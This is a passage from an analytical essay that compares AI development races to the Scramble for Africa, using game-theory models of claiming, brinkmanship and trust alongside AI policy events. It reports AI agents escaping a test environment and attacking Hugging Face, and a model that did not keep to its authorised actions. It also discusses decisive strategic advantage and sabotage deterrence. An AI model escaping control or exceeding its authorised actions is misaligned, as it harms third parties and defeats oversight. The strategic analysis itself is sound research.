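The condition for claiming early shows why a promise of free trade might have slowed the Scramble if governments had been able to rely on it. In the earlier example, with a later claim worth W = 12, a claim now worth N = 4 and no loss from being shut out, the threshold was 2/3. If being shut out would also cost the power L = 6 in lost trade, the threshold falls to

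(12 − 4)/(12 + 6) = 8/18 = 4/9.

A power that sees an even chance of losing the territory would now claim it instead of waiting, because waiting is worth only 3 on average. Fear of exclusion alone has brought the claim forward, since the land is no more valuable than before and the rival is no more likely to come.

Two powers that both fear exclusion still do best if both wait, but each now needs to be more than 5/9 sure that the other will wait, up from 1/3 before. A credible guarantee of access would bring L back towards zero and lower that threshold, even if neither side trusted the other's intentions any more. The Berlin Act might have done this, but Leopold's concessions showed that its guarantee gave little protection.

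### Decisive strategic advantage

The largest version of L in AI comes from the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised in *Superintelligence* (2014). If automated research turned a short lead into a growing one, the leader could use its systems to get far ahead in weapons, cyber operations or industry. It could then disable or buy out competing projects before anyone caught up, and after that nobody could challenge it.

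Each step could fail. Better research doesn't immediately produce factories or missiles, and a state with nuclear weapons could still threaten retaliation. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. But it had a monopoly on only one kind of weapon, and had very few of them in the first years, while superintelligence might help with almost everything. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, argues that neither the United States nor China can achieve true dominance.

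Even a small chance that the argument is right has a large effect on the calculation. Take the earlier developer that would get 4 by rushing and 5 by coming second, and let p be the chance that the leader shuts everyone else out for good, at a cost of L to the latecomer. On average, coming second is worth

5(1 − p) − pL.

Coming second is worth less than 4 when p is greater than 1/(5 + L). Rushing can make sense only if p exceeds about 9 per cent when L is 6, or 1 per cent when L is 95. If L is 95 and p is 10 per cent, coming second is worth −5, and the developer should rush if it thinks a rival has more than a 47 per cent chance of coming first.

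Anyone can therefore justify almost any hurry by assuming a large enough L, so most of the argument should be about p, for which nobody has good evidence. The calculation also assumes that rushing is safe. If hurried development could cause a disaster, N is lower and may be negative.

### The founders of OpenAI

Court records in *Musk v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company he helped found, contain unusually direct evidence of this fear. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The next year Musk wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him extreme stress, and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy.

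Fear that one laboratory would dominate AI helped lead to the founding of several others. By September 2017 some of OpenAI's founders had begun to fear one another. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk and Altman that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can), and objected to a corporate structure that could let Musk become the dictator. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, for reasons that included disagreements over safety, and Musk founded another competitor, xAI, in 2023.

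The emails are best read somewhat cautiously, because the parties to a lawsuit chose which ones to publicise, and in 2015 Altman was writing to a potential backer who was already worried about Google. Still, the founders wrote them before the lawsuit, and several people expressed the fear in private correspondence over more than two years.

The founders also presented OpenAI as an open alternative. In January 2016, a month after they announced it, Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. The resemblance to Leopold is limited, since Sutskever was partly worried about safety and OpenAI had signed no treaty. But in both cases, people backed a newcomer to prevent a monopoly and had no reliable way to hold it to its promise of openness.

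### Exclusion so far

The clearest case of deliberate exclusion is the American ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical essay from 2025, describes how the controls expanded from October 2022, first to the most powerful chips and the machines that make them, then to many more Chinese companies. In April 2025 the government also stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. The essay attributes much of this to a belief in Washington that whoever reached AGI first would have a decisive strategic advantage, so on its account the United States excluded China partly out of fear of being shut out itself.

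The policy has since loosened. The Trump administration allowed H20 sales again in the summer of 2025, and that December it agreed to sales of the stronger H200 in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying American chips. HotHardware reported in *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* that Nvidia's revenue forecast in August 2026 assumed no data-centre sales to China. China had also restricted exports of rare earths and other critical minerals. The ban, which was meant to preserve a lead, had given China a strong reason to make its own chips, and Huawei was trying to build a chip supply chain that didn't depend on the United States.

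AI companies have restricted their strongest models as well. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, with paying subscribers to follow within days. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. Google also restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced at the end of September.

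The companies had a plausible safety reason for at least the cyber restrictions, and some of the delays were short, which is very different from a rubber concession. But outsiders can struggle to tell caution from favouritism, much as British officials disagreed about the purpose of Stanley's treaties. A bank outside the group can't check its software with the best tool, while a competitor inside it can.

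Commercial rivalry is a simpler explanation for what happened to Cursor, a coding-tool company that had relied heavily on other companies' models. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. SpaceX's group includes Musk's AI business. Anthropic had similarly cut back Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy the start-up. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI.

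Cursor could still use other suppliers, so the loss was far from total. But a company that builds on a competitor's model is like a Manchester merchant trading on a coast that France might annex, and the obvious protection is to own a model. Cursor had released its own in October 2025.

### Whether the United States and China are racing

American officials often describe AI as a race with China. Whether that description is accurate depends partly on what the two countries are supposed to be racing for. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 academic publications up to 2024 and major policy documents. Writers who accept the idea of an AI cold war point to the military uses of AI, the Pentagon's large contracts with technology companies and the Chinese army's interest in "intelligentized warfare". Critics reply that Americans exaggerate China's strength,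 and one of them counts 61 notable models from the United States and 15 from China. That count is now old, and DeepSeek's models of late 2024 and early 2025 showed that a Chinese company could build advanced AI despite American export controls on chips.

A better objection is that China may not be racing to build superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) reports that China's main AI plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The latest five-year plan mentions general AI only cautiously. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a state rushing to superintelligence probably would. This is fairly good evidence against a Chinese crash programme, though a secret one wouldn't appear in a published plan. Some of China's restraint may also come from the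 chip controls, because companies that can't buy enough chips have little choice but to compete on efficiency and adoption.

Transformer also shows who gains from talk of a race. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the AI war. His company had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. OpenAI's 2025 submission on federal AI policy mentioned China more than thirty times, including in its arguments for more data centres and looser copyright rules. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", which one official later concluded was a sales pitch.

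Bright's merchants had money at stake, but an interested party can still be right, and a monopoly did come to the Congo. Transformer discloses its own connections. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supported some of the think tanks that the article credits with shaping the chip controls. The article also draws on a paper that its author is writing with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the supposed race to a decisive strategic advantage is a fiction. The article and *The Most Dangerous Fiction* therefore shouldn't count as independent support for the same conclusion.

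A false belief that a rival is racing can start a race. Suppose China means to wait, and the true chance that it will rush is only 20 per cent, but Washington puts it at 50 per cent. That is above the threshold of 4/9, so Washington rushes. China sees this and rushes too.

Something like this happened in the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. In September 1961 American intelligence put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 long-range missiles, fewer than the United States had. The United States still deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built up its own force later in the decade. Other causes contributed on both sides, but the mistaken estimate had helped create political support for the American programme.

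Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could start one and make people less careful about safety. Transformer reported a small piece of evidence for this. The AI Action Plan that the United States published in 2025 opens by declaring a race for global dominance. When it came out, a participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that it made work harder for Chinese advocates of safeguards. But talk of a race has not prevented all cooperation. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks.

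### Lost trade and permanent subordination

The losses that European merchants feared in Africa were small and mostly reversible. By Bright's figure, the whole Congo trade was equal to less than half of 1 per cent of Britain's overseas trade, and merchants who lost it could look for customers elsewhere. Governments could also keep bargaining after dividing the land. In 1898 Britain and France promised each other's traders equal treatment for thirty years in their colonies from the Ivory Coast to Nigeria.

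David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, described a loss of roughly this kind when he defined winning as a world that runs on American technology rather than Chinese. A country that lost that contest would lose sales and influence, but could try to win them back. If one side gained a decisive strategic advantage, the others might have nothing left to bargain with. They would be more like the African states than like a European power shut out of the Congo.

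This also makes promises of access less reassuring. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies take the lead in AI, restrict its rivals' access to chips and eventually offer them a share of the benefits if they stopped competing. A rival that accepted would depend on the coalition's goodwill, as the merchants on the Congo had depended on Leopold's. The merchants at least had governments that could put pressure on Leopold, and it still took more than twenty years to remove him.

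## Brinkmanship

When two European governments wanted the same part of Africa, they usually bargained, because few places seemed worth a European war. But a government could also try brinkmanship, which meant refusing to bargain, letting the danger of war grow and waiting for the other side to give way. Britain did this to France in 1898 over a ruined fort on the White Nile, and the two countries came closer to war than at any other time in the Scramble.

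### The Fashoda crisis

Many French politicians regretted that France had not joined Britain in occupying Egypt in 1882. Some thought a French post on the upper Nile would force Britain to negotiate over Egypt or even leave it. Victor Prompt, a French engineer, suggested in 1893 that a dam there could control Egypt's water. The idea was impractical, but it alarmed British officials. French colonial enthusiasts also wanted a belt of territory from the Atlantic to the Red Sea, which would have cut across the Cape-to-Cairo line that Cecil Rhodes wanted for Britain. In March 1895 Sir Edward Grey, a junior foreign minister, warned in the House of Commons that Britain would regard a French expedition to the upper Nile as an "unfriendly act".

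France sent one the next year. Captain Jean-Baptiste Marchand led 12 Frenchmen and 120 West African soldiers, and they took a dismantled steamboat across the watershed between the Congo and the Nile. They reached Fashoda, in what is now South Sudan, on 10 July 1898. Another French party, led by Christian de Bonchamps, was supposed to meet them from Ethiopia but never got there. Marchand signed a treaty of protection with the ruler of the local Shilluk people, who later told the British that he had signed no such treaty.

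Meanwhile Sir Herbert Kitchener was conquering Sudan from the north with an Anglo-Egyptian army. He defeated the main Sudanese force at Omdurman on 2 September, then opened sealed orders that sent him upriver to find the French. He arrived at Fashoda on 19 September with five gunboats and about 1,500 British, Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers. Marchand told him that the French would not leave without orders from Paris and would die at their posts if attacked. Kitchener did not try to force them out. He wore an Egyptian uniform and raised the Egyptian flag at some distance from the French one, and the two men agreed that this did not settle who owned the place. They drank whisky together and left the matter to their governments.

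The governments were less friendly. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, refused to discuss frontiers until Marchand had gone. Théophile Delcassé, the new French foreign minister, wanted at least an outlet on the Nile in return for withdrawing him. Newspapers in both countries demanded firmness, and in October the Royal Navy drafted war orders and mobilised its reserves.

France was in a poor position to fight. Its navy was much weaker than Britain's, and Delcassé could communicate with Marchand only with British help. The Dreyfus affair, over a Jewish officer whom a court martial had wrongly convicted of treason, had set much of the country against the army, and the French government fell on 25 October. Russia, France's ally, offered no encouragement. Delcassé said, "They have soldiers. We only have arguments." He also hoped for Britain's friendship in any future war with Germany.

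On 3 November the new French government ordered Marchand to withdraw. The French and British had not fired a shot at each other. In March 1899 the two governments made the watershed between the Nile and the Congo their frontier, which kept France out of the Nile valley. The outcome was a public humiliation for France, but within six years the two countries had settled their colonial disputes in the Entente Cordiale.

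### A game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. If neither swerves, both crash. The table gives illustrative payoffs for a crisis of this kind, with side A's payoff listed first.

| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 1, 1 | −2, 5 |
| A stands firm | 5, −2 | −20, −20 |

Let y be the chance that B yields. Standing firm is worth 5y − 20(1 − y) to A on average, and yielding is worth y − 2(1 − y). Standing firm is better when

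25y − 20 > 3y − 2, or y > 18/22 = 9/11.

So A should stand firm only if it is more than about 82 per cent sure that B will yield. By late October 1898 Salisbury could reasonably have been that sure, because he had ten times as many men on the spot, a far stronger navy and an opponent in political turmoil. The table gives both sides equal payoffs, but France would also have lost more than Britain in a war.

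Now suppose that a player counts only 6 of the 20 in losses, because other people would bear the rest or because it doesn't believe the disaster would be so bad. Standing firm is then worth 11y − 6, and the threshold falls to 1/2. In the game's mixed equilibrium, each side's uncertainty about the other leaves it indifferent between its two choices. If both players count the full 20, each stands firm with probability 2/11 in this equilibrium, and they crash about 3 per cent of the time. If both count only 6, each stands firm half the time, and they crash in a quarter of cases.

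Chicken also changes the value of reassurance. In the earlier example of claiming territory, a believable promise to wait helped both powers. But in chicken, each player wants to do the opposite of its rival, so if A promises to yield and B believes it, B will stand firm.

A government that prefers −2 to −20 can't easily convince anyone that it would go to war over a swamp. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, offered an answer in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A government can create some risk of war, which neither side fully controls, without threatening to start one on purpose. The other side must then decide whether to keep running that risk. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". At Fashoda, a sentry might have fired, or public anger might have made it impossible for any French minister to retreat.

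The payoffs show how much risk a side would accept. Suppose A expects B to give way eventually, but war may break out first with probability r. Holding on is worth 5(1 − r) − 20r, or 5 − 25r, which is better than the −2 from yielding as long as r is below 7/25, or 28 per cent. A side that values war at −6 instead of −20 will accept a risk of up to 7/11, about 64 per cent, so the side that worries less about war has an advantage. If A thinks losing is as bad as war, at −20, it will accept any risk short of certainty. Fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage can lead an AI developer or a government to see losing that way.

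### Accepting accidents to keep pace

The parallel between AI races and Fashoda is an inference, and it covers two different dangers. One is that developers will train or release systems before they know how to control them, because a rival is doing the same.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind a rival. They compare this with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Katzke and Futerman show how a government could reach that decision. Suppose the US government thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about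 its own survival will then build one, even though humanity would be safer if nobody did.

Salisbury let the risk of war grow so that France would withdraw. A developer that cuts its safety testing from six weeks to two is only trying to save a month. The extra risk is a side effect, and its rivals may not know about it. If they find out, they are as likely to cut their own testing as to drop out. Cutting tests can therefore lead to the same disaster as brinkmanship without giving anyone the bargaining advantage that made brinkmanship attractive.

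Several companies have included provisions about their rivals' behaviour in their safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

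This is sensible enough for a single company. If another developer has already released a model that helps people make weapons, withholding a similar one protects few people. But if every company has such a clause, one careless developer can lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI's last condition limits this, because a company that must stay more careful than its rival can't lower its standard to the rival's level.

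Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Since leads at the frontier have been short, that condition could excuse it from pausing most of the time. The old pledge had committed Anthropic to yield whatever its rivals did, which puts a player at a disadvantage in a game of chicken and gives its rivals no reason to yield too.

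### Threats of sabotage

The other danger is closer to Fashoda. A state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence might threaten to stop it by force.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect brinkmanship and want to make it safer. They propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with covert interference, go on to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Knowing this, no state would make the attempt. One of the colleagues, Alexandr Wang, had run an advertisement calling for an American victory in AI, but the proposal would make outright victory very difficult.

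A threat of this kind needs a visible line that the rival must not cross. Grey's 1895 warning set one for France, and Britain could see when Marchand had crossed it. But a state can't easily see when an AI project has become dangerous. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's designers acknowledge. If a state misjudges its rival's progress, it may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

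Sabotage might also fail. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other covert interference, states could threaten only missile strikes, and the result would be dangerously unstable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, are also sceptical. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is better to stabilise the threats than to hope nobody makes them. This is a reasonable answer to people who think MAIM is too aggressive, but it is less convincing to those who think the threats wouldn't work.

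Katzke and Futerman use the same expectation to argue against racing at all. A superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. The rival would therefore have to act before the system was finished, and might prefer a limited attack to permanent insecurity. The racing state could avoid this if its rival didn't understand what was at stake, but then it would have no rival to race. It could work in secret, but a project that large would be very hard to hide. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time for safety work. The rival's spies could also erase the racing state's lead by stealing its models, and protecting the models from theft would give the rival more reason to attack.

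In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think a deliberate preventive war is less likely than that, though they don't rule it out. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and it might do so again if a rival's AI was plainly improving itself very fast. Rendall and coauthors also worry about unplanned wars. AI could shorten the time to decide in a crisis, and because governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, both sides might expect to win. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, would be especially dangerous. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also wrote *Against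 racing to AGI*, so the two papers are not independent.

If policymakers dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, they won't bomb a data centre to prevent it, but they won't insist on careful testing either.

### Chicken or a problem of trust

Katzke and Futerman call the AI race a trust dilemma rather than a game of chicken. As in the earlier example of claiming territory, each state would hold back if it expected the other to. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

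Let p be the probability that the other state will hold back. Holding back has an expected payoff of 10p, and racing has an expected payoff of 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when p > 1/9. With these payoffs, a state needs only a little trust in the other to justify holding back, and inspections wouldn't have to be perfect to provide it.

Which game fits depends mainly on the value of winning alone. Katzke and Futerman put it at only 2 because they expect even the winner of a race to face war, loss of control or the end of its own democracy. A government that thought it could avoid these dangers might put the value at 12, more than it would get from cooperating. Inspections showing that its rival was holding back would then only confirm that it had a chance to win alone. The two sides might also value winning differently, so that one would cooperate if it trusted the other, while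 the other would still prefer to win alone.

### What happened in simulated races

In *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game about competition over AI, human players face some of these choices. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 players. Two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team commits to its research and up to two policy actions before it knows what the others have chosen, and it may keep some of its choices secret. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which could change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. If a team deploys it, whether the system is safe depends partly on a dice roll.

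In "quite a few games", the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing. The few agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly often broke down because somebody cheated. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the deploying team a chance to delay because of imminent safety concerns, and no team took it. Some players did agree to pause earlier, before anyone reached the most advanced systems, and those games often ended better.

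The refusal to delay is striking because many of the players knew a good deal about AI risk, and some worked on it. But the game may have encouraged this refusal. Teams often reached the final technology on the last turn, so a team that waited had no later turn in which to benefit. Each team also had its own victory conditions, and losing the dice roll did players no real harm. The three facilitators had helped design the game and decided how its events unfolded, and they filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. The simulations therefore show that informed people can persuade themselves to attack or to deploy AI hastily under these rules, but not how often a real government would do so.

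### Restraint in 2026

Real developers did stop, at least for a while, in 2026. In July about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes this as the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it disclosed that it had also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Later in September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it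 was authorised to do.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a general slowdown on 12 September in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted independent evaluators inside the companies, common safety standards and international coordination on the rate of progress. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI And Anthropic Negotiate Deal To Stress Test Each Other's AI Systems* reports that Altman promised within hours to give evaluators the same access, and that Musk replied, "Dario is right." OpenAI and Anthropic were also discussing testing each other's models. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* adds that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay. It also lists products that the companies launched in early October, including a cheaper Claude model. These launches don't prove that the endorsements were empty, because a company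 can release a small model while it slows work on its largest.

American law makes it difficult for the companies to slow down together. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that an agreement among competitors to slow development could illegally restrict output under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Existing exemptions cover only part of what such an agreement would need. A company can pause on its own without antitrust risk, but doing so puts it at the greatest disadvantage if its rivals continue.

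According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that the company would extend it if the safeguards weren't good enough by then. Smaller-scale research continued. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and more than a hundred other employees were following them.

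Amodei also proposed federal rules, because he thought voluntary measures would not bind everyone. The rules would bar a company from using a much more capable new model to help improve its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days. Altman and Greg Brockman replied within hours with a plan to cap how far superintelligence could exceed human abilities, and to raise the cap as safety methods improved. They wanted common rules so that careful companies would not lose to reckless ones. But UA.News points out that their plan didn't specify the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips AI companies use, disagreed that the industry should slow down.

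OpenAI's pauses followed alarming behaviour by its own systems, so they are evidence that a developer will stop when it can see the danger. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint in advance, and it came only nine months after the company weakened its pledge to pause. The delay wasn't obviously expensive, though. Anthropic had just raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, and its share price rose 16 per cent on the day of the announcement. The six-week delay was also slightly shorter than the median lead at the frontier. It is much less clear whether Anthropic would wait six months while a competitor passed it.

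### When withdrawal doesn't end the danger

French ministers in 1898 could judge what a war with Britain would mean by comparing the two navies, and they knew that the danger would pass if Marchand left Fashoda. AI developers have to rely on theory to judge the danger they face, and they can't be sure that it would pass if one of them backed down.

Experts disagree about how great the danger is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Two developers with the same evidence can therefore estimate their losses differently, one at 20 and the other at 6, and the developer with the lower estimate is more likely to stay in the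 race.

Withdrawal may also leave much of the danger in place. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains this by comparison with a nuclear standoff. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons, V the value of winning, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I the cost of acting. If waiting is worth about zero, a strike pays only when

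V > [I + (1 − π)D]/π.

With π = 1/2, D = 20 and I = 1, V must exceed 22. If D rises to 40, V must exceed 42. So the worse the war would be, the more reason each side has to wait. In a race to build AI, however, a follower also suffers if the leader loses control of its system. Because waiting doesn't guarantee survival in that case, a larger D discourages racing much less.

The earlier payoffs show how this affects the decision to withdraw. Suppose a crisis like Fashoda carries a 15 per cent risk of a disaster worth −20. Leaving the prize aside, a state that stays in loses 3 on average. A state that withdraws loses 2 in position but removes the risk, so withdrawing is better. Now suppose two AI developers together create the same 15 per cent risk, and either alone would create a 10 per cent risk. A developer that stays in again loses 3 on average. One that withdraws loses 2 in position and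 an average of 2 more from the remaining risk, or 4 in all. Both developers therefore stay in, although both would be safer if they stopped together.

The result depends on how much withdrawing changes the rival's risk. If the rival had been copying the leader or hurrying to catch up, the remaining risk might fall from 10 per cent to 3 per cent, and the loss from withdrawing would be only 2.6. A developer that withdraws can also put its researchers to work on safety and give away the results. Rendall and colleagues cite a Cold War precedent, in which the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States would not have benefited from a Soviet accident, just as no country would benefit if a rival lost control of a superintelligence.

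## The number of racers

Fourteen states sent delegates to the Berlin Conference, and half of them took African territory. Austria-Hungary, Denmark, the Netherlands, Russia, Sweden-Norway and the United States took none, and the Ottoman Empire later lost its last African provinces. Even the seven weren't all racers in the same sense, since Spain took little and Belgium held nothing until it took over Leopold's Congo in 1908. Companies and individual adventurers made many of the claims, sometimes before any government had asked for them.

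In September 2026 the leading American AI developers also signed a joint agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord is a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, and Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that it contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Leaving out Nvidia gives five frontier developers, which matches Ferguson's estimate from June. A looser count would add Microsoft and Amazon, which also train models, and four Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, for a total of eleven, just under Ferguson's maximum of a dozen. France has Mistral, but Ferguson found its best model in 114th place on one ranking.

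Nearly all of these companies are American or Chinese. The Scramble involved seven states with a handful of large companies under them, while the AI race involves two states with about ten such companies.

### How companies drew governments in

In late 1884 Carl Peters, a 28-year-old German with no official position, travelled inland from the East African coast and collected about a dozen treaties in a few weeks. The German government had warned him not to expect its protection. But when he brought the treaties to Berlin, Bismarck adopted them, and the emperor signed a charter on 27 February 1885, the day after the Berlin Conference closed. That summer German warships forced the Sultan of Zanzibar to drop his claim to the area. In 1890 Peters signed a treaty with the king of Buganda, but before he got back to the coast, Germany had given up any claim to Buganda in its boundary agreement with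 Britain.

George Goldie merged the British trading firms on the lower Niger into one company in 1879. The British government turned down his first request for a charter. He then bought out his French competitors shortly before the Berlin Conference, so British delegates could argue that only British firms traded there, and he got his charter in 1886. A decade later, French troops were moving into Borgu, on the edge of the company's territory, and the company couldn't keep them out. Britain had to raise its own force, and soon afterwards bought out the company.

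Cecil Rhodes's company caused a more serious quarrel. At the end of 1895 its administrator, Leander Starr Jameson, led several hundred men into the Transvaal, a Boer republic, hoping to set off a revolt. They surrendered within days. The British government condemned the raid, though historians still argue about how much the colonial secretary, Joseph Chamberlain, knew beforehand. The German emperor publicly congratulated the Transvaal's president, which infuriated the British.

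Governments generally adopted a claim when it required little of them and a rival might otherwise take the land, but disowned it when it endangered a relationship they valued more.

AI companies also try to draw governments in. Ferguson reports that in May 2026 Anthropic urged American policymakers to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It wanted them to further restrict Chinese access to computing power and to stop Chinese companies from copying American models by training on their outputs. Goldie had wanted similar help against the French. But Peters's treaties were worth little until Bismarck adopted them, whereas an AI model works even if a government refuses to recognise or buy it.

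Beijing has taken more of the initiative with its companies. In 2017 it chose Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek to lead national AI platforms for particular uses, such as self-driving cars and medical imaging. Even so, Chinese companies can go further than official policy, and from abroad their ambitions can easily look like the government's. China's main AI plan does not mention superintelligence, but in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards it, with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used his announcement to argue that an American moratorium would hand China an advantage.

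The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that countries as well as firms compete over AI. Ferguson hopes that arms control between the superpowers would reduce the companies' need to behave like Mafia families. The Anglo-German agreement of 1890 gives this some support, since the two governments settled the matter of Buganda without consulting Peters. But Peters had no German competitor there. A charter usually reserved a region for one company, while the United States has five frontier developers competing at home. OpenAI would still be competing with Anthropic after an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

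### A model with any number of teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race that later researchers have often built on. In the model, n teams compete. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

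A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large μ means skill matters more than cutting corners, because dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score.

Suppose two teams have e = 1 and μ = 2, and neither knows even its own capability. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, or ε/2. Each extra win is worth se, which is s here, so the gain is sε/2. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and the cut makes a disaster more likely in those cases, for an expected loss of ε/2. The gain never exceeds the loss, so both teams choose complete safety. In general, each team chooses s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

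If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1),

again up to 1. In this example that is x/2, so weak teams take more risk than strong ones.

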